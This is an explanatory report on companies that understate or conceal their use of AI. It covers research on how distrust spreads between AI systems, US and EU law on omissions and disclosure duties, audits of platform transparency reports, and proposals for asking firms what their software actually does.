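People who hear that one AI system has failed tend to think worse of other AI systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 experiments on the use of AI in government, with 3,724 participants. In one example, participants learned that either an algorithm or an official had made mistakes with public benefits, then judged a different algorithm or official. The algorithm's failure hurt opinions of the other algorithm more than the official's failure hurt opinions of the other official. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as much alike, while knowing that one official's carelessness is little evidence about another's.

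Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis similarly found that when a chatbot acted immorally, participants thought worse of chatbots in general. In a second experiment, which gave the wrongdoer more of an individual identity, the effect persisted for AI but not for people.

Doubting one AI product because another failed is sometimes reasonable, since many products run on the same few models and can share their faults. It makes much less sense to doubt a hospital's scan-reading software because a chatbot invented a court case.

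Participants in these experiments were told that both systems were AI. Distrust should not spread to a product that nobody recognises as AI, though the experiments did not test this. If so, a company that labels its product as AI loses trust whenever another company's AI fails, and it can avoid that loss by dropping the label. Hidden AI can also hurt honest companies when it is exposed, since the loss of trust may spread to products whose makers disclosed their AI.

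Leaving AI unlabelled can make people overestimate and underestimate risk at the same time, because it hides successes as well as failures. Suppose the 500 chatbot failures in the earlier example came from 1 million conversations, and the 500 scoring failures from 10 million decisions. AI as a whole then fails once in 11,000 uses. Someone who sees the 250 recorded failures and counts only the 1 million conversations as AI will estimate one failure in 4,000 uses, nearly three times the true rate. The same person may see only 25 recorded failures for the scoring software and estimate one failure in 400,000 decisions, when the true rate is one in 20,000.

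Such a person might support strict rules for chatbots but see no need for any on credit scoring. They might also refuse a useful medical tool because it is labelled as AI, then accept a worse one that has no label.

No published study links companies' understatement of AI to measured views of risk. The surveys show that people overlook AI, and the experiments show that distrust spreads between systems that people know to be AI, but the connection between these findings is an inference. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by showing two groups the same news stories about software failures, mentioning the AI in every story for one group and only in the chatbot stories for the other. They could then ask both groups how often they expect a chatbot, a credit model and a hospital's triage system to go wrong.

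## Is understating AI unlawful, and what can detect it?

An employer that replaces staff with AI but leaves New York's automation box empty has given the state a wrong answer. Most companies that understate their AI are never asked about it directly, and US law is much more lenient about silence than about wrong answers.

### When silence becomes deception

The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the false impression is material, meaning it matters to what they buy. *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Troutman, applies this test to exaggerated AI claims, but the test applies equally to claims that understate AI.

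The imaginary lender's claim that "a loan officer makes every decision" is a half-truth if the officer spends four seconds on each file and nearly always follows the model's score. The claim may be accurate, but it leaves out what an applicant would need to know to understand it, and the FTC can treat that as deception. "We do not use generative AI in lending" would be a harder case, because the FTC would have to show that reasonable applicants took it to mean the lender used no AI at all.

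A lender that says nothing about how it makes decisions has made a pure omission. In 1984 the FTC ruled that International Harvester, a tractor maker, had acted unfairly but not deceptively when it failed to properly warn farmers that hot fuel could spurt from the tank. It didn't find deception partly because buyers have countless wrong beliefs about products, and sellers can't be liable for all of them. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Being wrongly refused a mortgage might meet that test, but unknowingly buying an AI-written novel probably wouldn't.

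Securities law makes a similar distinction. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission can't support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against misleading statements to investors, but a half-truth can. The Court likened a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

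Silence is also unlawful where another law requires disclosure. A company selling new shares to the public has to disclose certain facts about its business, and a US lender that refuses credit generally has to give its main reasons or offer to give them. But an applicant can learn that the reason was a short employment history without learning that the lender used a model to assess it.

### Why the penalties run one way

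Regulators have mostly punished companies for exaggerating their AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 over AI claims that the SEC called false. Troutman counts 13 FTC actions against AI washing. One was against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the FTC said testing had shown it to be 53% accurate. The largest sum came from a private lawsuit, in which Apple agreed in May 2026 to a proposed $250 million settlement with iPhone buyers who said it had advertised AI features before they were ready.

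No SEC or FTC case seems to have punished a company mainly for hiding AI from people who would have objected to it. The closest is probably the FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company. Everalbum had falsely told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they switched it on. For most of them it was already on, and they couldn't switch it off. The company paid no fine, but it had to delete the models it had built from users' photos. In 2023 the FTC also complained that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid hadn't told shoppers about its face recognition and had discouraged employees from mentioning it, but the main charge was that the system had wrongly flagged people as shoplifters.

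European data protection law has come closer to punishing companies for staying silent. In 2023 Berlin's regulator fined a bank €300,000 because it wouldn't explain why its software had rejected a customer's credit card application. But the customer already knew that the decision was automated, so the fine wasn't for concealing that.

Hidden AI is also harder to prosecute for practical reasons. A regulator investigating AI washing can start with an advertisement and ask for the evidence behind it, since companies need a reasonable basis before making a factual claim. Hidden AI leaves no advertisement, and the people it affects don't know they have grounds to complain. If they find out, they still have to show they lost something. Apple's customers could argue they had paid extra for missing features, but an airline passenger would have to show that the fare would have been lower if a person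 had set it. Investors will seldom sue either, because most of them like AI.

Competitors may be better placed to challenge an outright denial. The Lanham Act lets a company sue a rival for false advertising, and if the advertised claim is literally false, a court can presume that it deceived customers. Troutman's example is a product sold as "AI-powered" that contains no AI. A translation agency that advertised "no AI" while selling machine output would presumably also be making a literally false claim, and agencies that use human translators would have an obvious injury if they had lost work to it. They would have a much weaker case against an agency that didn't mention its use of AI.

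### What companies now have to disclose

Legislators have begun to create disclosure duties specific to AI and algorithms. The table lists the main ones in force in December 2026, along with a way to comply with each that would tell people little.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | How to comply without informing anyone |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), since August 2026 | The provider of a chatbot or other interactive system tells its users | Label the chatbot and leave out the model that decides the case |
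| Article 50(2), since August 2026, or December for older systems | The provider of a generative system marks its output for detection software | Use a mark that people can't see |
| Article 50(3), since August 2026 | A firm that uses AI to read emotions or sort people by their bodies tells those people | Say that the system is running, but not what the firm does with the results |
| Article 50(4), since August 2026 | A firm that publishes deepfakes, or AI text on matters of public interest, tells the audience | For text, have an editor approve it, which removes the duty |
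| New York's pricing notice, since November 2025 | A seller tells consumers that an algorithm used their personal data | Print the required sentence beside every price |
| Utah's rule on generative AI, since 2024 | A business tells a customer who clearly asks | Wait for the question |
| California's rule on companion chatbots, since January 2026 | The operator tells users who might take the chatbot for a person | Say that it is artificial and nothing else |
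| Illinois's employment rule, since January 2026 | An employer tells applicants and staff | Say "we use AI in recruitment", unless the state demands more detail |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) address some of these tricks. A provider can't rely on calling its chatbot an "assistant", on a general notice that "Services on this website use AI", or on a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models). A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough by itself either. The guidelines aren't binding, but a company that ignores them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

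A bigger weakness of Article 50(1) is that it covers only AI that deals with people directly. According to the European Commission, it doesn't apply when customer service staff use AI to help them answer, as long as they properly review the AI-written reply and send it themselves. The mere possibility of human review isn't enough. The Commission says the article also doesn't apply when software supports a decision behind the scenes. A health insurer could therefore label its chatbot clearly but not tell patients about the model that estimates how long they should stay in rehabilitation, even though that estimate affects their claims.

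Another article of the Act does cover that kind of system. It requires firms to tell people when high-risk AI makes, or helps make, decisions about them. But it is one of the postponed high-risk rules, and it depends on the firm accepting that its system is high-risk.

Legislators gave older generative systems until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, the only such delay in Article 50, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising*. Ball (2026) points out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a provider can comply fully while a person who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The duty also exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the material, which might well cover what YouTube did to its creators' Shorts.

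The exemption for text is stricter than it looks. The Commission says that an editor must engage with the substance, not just check the spelling, and that the exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. Readers can't tell whether a publisher has met these conditions, so the rule depends on publishers keeping records and on someone asking for them.

New York instead requires sellers to display a fixed sentence: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Sellers can't soften the wording, and Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026) reports that the requirement survived a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Kelley Drye's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect* puts the penalty at up to $1,000 per violation, but the state's attorney general must first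 send a warning and give the seller time to comply. A company therefore risks little by waiting for the warning before it complies.

The sentence doesn't reveal which data the seller used or whether that data raised the price. Sellers also don't have to show it when their algorithm responds only to general conditions such as demand or stock levels, according to Duane Morris' *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026). If Delta's account to the senators is correct, the airline doesn't have to show New Yorkers the sentence, no matter how much of its pricing the software does.

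New York's legislators seem to have concluded that a notice isn't enough. In June 2026 they voted to ban pricing based on personal data and sent the bill to Governor Hochul (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). New York City's council approved its own ban in November (Law360, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). Courts may rule further on such laws. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, reads a recent federal ruling as a sign that laws on personalised pricing face free-speech questions.

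### Four ways to find hidden AI

The easiest check is to compare what a company tells different audiences. Anyone can do it, and reporters and senators used it to find contradictions in Delta's statements. But it can't show which version is true, and it misses a company that says equally little to everyone.

Contracts and technical records are much better evidence of what a system does. A vendor's invoices show what the firm bought, and access logs show whether a reviewer opened a file and for how long. But outsiders usually need a court or regulator to get these records, which can take years, as it did in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth.

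Records of what software does seldom explain why a company kept quiet about it, but employees can. The public knows about Fei-Fei Li's instruction to avoid mentioning AI only because somebody leaked the email, and leaking is risky. An employee who goes to the SEC instead gets legal protection and, if the case brings in more than $1 million, 10–30% of the money. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

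These protections mostly cover reports of unlawful conduct or serious danger, which leaves a gap for understatement. A salesperson whose manager bans the word "AI" from brochures may have nothing unlawful to report. California's SB 53 wouldn't help the salesperson either, because it protects some employees of the largest AI developers, mainly those whose job is to manage catastrophic risks. A duty to disclose therefore informs customers and also gives employees a breach they can safely report.

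The fourth check is an independent audit, which gives auditors at some distance from the company access to its internal records. The DSA requires large online platforms in the EU to undergo one every year.

### What the platform auditors missed

Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, analysed the first 19 of these audits, which platforms published in late 2024. Each platform hires and pays its own auditor, and the accounting firm EY carried out nine of the 19. Every report except Wikipedia's contained exceptions or substantive remarks, so the auditors weren't simply lenient. Zalando's auditors recalculated published figures from the company's internal data and got different numbers. LinkedIn's auditors abandoned part of their task because the company had no record of how it compiled its transparency report.

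Zornetta found, however, that few of the auditors systematically checked the transparency reports against the statements of reasons in the EU's database. X had reported 19,828 automated actions against breaches of its own rules, but the database had no entry in which X said it had used automation. Its auditor still found X fully compliant with the duty to submit statements. The auditor also faulted X's report for leaving out the error rates of its automated systems, so it had looked at automation without noticing the mismatch.

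Zornetta counts seven of the 17 platforms with this duty as having problems. For two of them, Facebook and Instagram, the auditors gave no verdict because the European Commission was already investigating. Most of the faults were late or missing statements. YouTube, for instance, sent 14% of its statements after its own four-day target. An audit can thus confirm that a company filed its statements and still not test whether the answers in them were right.

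A computer could do the comparison that the auditors skipped. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that first extracts each total from a platform's report, such as the number of comments it removed for hate speech. It then adds up the database entries for the same period, type of content and violation, and flags any difference. Many platforms publish their totals in PDFs and charts, which makes them harder to extract.

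This would have flagged X and Meta quickly. However, the platforms write both records themselves, so the procedure tests only whether the records agree. A platform that described its automated removals as human in both places would pass. Tessa and colleagues suggest a second check, in which regulators or approved researchers use their right to request platform data, reconstruct the statements the platform should have filed and compare them with those it did file. This would be good at finding missing statements, but it would expose a false claim of human review only if the data recorded who or what made each decision, so regulators should ask for those logs specifically.

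Zornetta wants auditors to be explicitly required to check that the two records agree, and platforms to explain how their totals relate to their database entries. Both ideas are sensible. A further suggestion is to let smaller platforms generate their reports directly from the database. This would save them work, but the two records would then always match, and outsiders would lose the discrepancy that exposed the false labels.

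### Asking what a system does

Many of these disputes begin with a question such as "Do you use AI?", which a company can answer in more than one way because even official bodies interpret the definition of AI differently. A regulator could instead ask what the software does and how often people overrule it.

Suppose the lender decides loans with a logistic regression model, which it doesn't consider AI. The table shows how the lender might answer the usual question and five others.

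| Question | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| Do you use AI to decide loan applications? | No |
| What does your software produce for each application? | A score, and a recommendation to approve or refuse |
| How many applications did it score last year? | 40,000 |
| In how many did an employee open the applicant's file before the decision? | 3,200 |
| How long did an employee typically spend on a decision? | Four seconds |
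| How often did the decision differ from the recommendation? | 400 times (1%) |

The first answer is defensible, but the regulator learns nothing from it. The others would be the same whether the lender used a neural network, a regression or a points table from the 1970s. They would also be easier to enforce, because a lender that claims its staff opened 30,000 files when its logs show 3,200 has made a plainly false statement, and the law handles those well. A lender that answers "no" to the first question can argue about definitions for years.

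The new questions have weaknesses too. The disagreement rate is hard to interpret unless the firm also tests what happens when it hides some of the recommendations from staff. A firm could also improve its rate by encouraging staff to overrule the software in cases that hardly matter. And the form would need to be limited to certain kinds of decisions, such as those about jobs, credit and medical care.

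The label still matters for some products. A person who wants a novel by a human author cares about how the book was made, and figures about overruled recommendations don't help them. For these products, it is better to ask which parts AI produced. New York could similarly change its layoff form to ask what work the dismissed employees did and who or what does it now.

### Objections to compulsory disclosure

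Some critics object that labels put honest firms at a disadvantage. Funding for AI projects fell after Kickstarter's rule, which suggests that disclosure does hurt firms, and trust falls even when disclosure is compulsory. But much of the unfairness comes from rivals that stay silent. In the translation example, an automated agency that disclosed its AI charged 60 while a silent competitor charged 100. If both have to disclose, both charge 60, and the honest agency is no longer at a disadvantage. This works only if somebody enforces the rule. If most firms expect to get away with silence, a new duty mainly adds to the burden on those that obey it. Compulsory disclosure also doesn't help an agency whose customers dislike its machine translations even though they are excellent, but customers are surely entitled to preferences that a seller thinks are mistaken.

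Another worry is that universal labels will lose their meaning. If 95 products in 100 carry an AI label, shoppers learn almost nothing from it and soon stop reading it. The European Commission acknowledges this risk, which it calls "banner blindness", and recommends notices that suit the context. The risk is a good reason not to put the same label on a spam filter and a credit model, but it is little reason to keep a refused applicant from knowing that software recommended the refusal, or to withhold figures from a regulator, since shoppers don't have to read those.

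Companies also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help attackers. A competitor could hardly copy a credit model from the lender's answers above, but the objection is stronger for fraud detection. If a bank announced that its staff review only payments above €5,000, thieves would steal €4,900 at a time. The bank could give that figure to its regulator in confidence and tell customers only that software screens their payments and how to reach a person if it blocks one by mistake.
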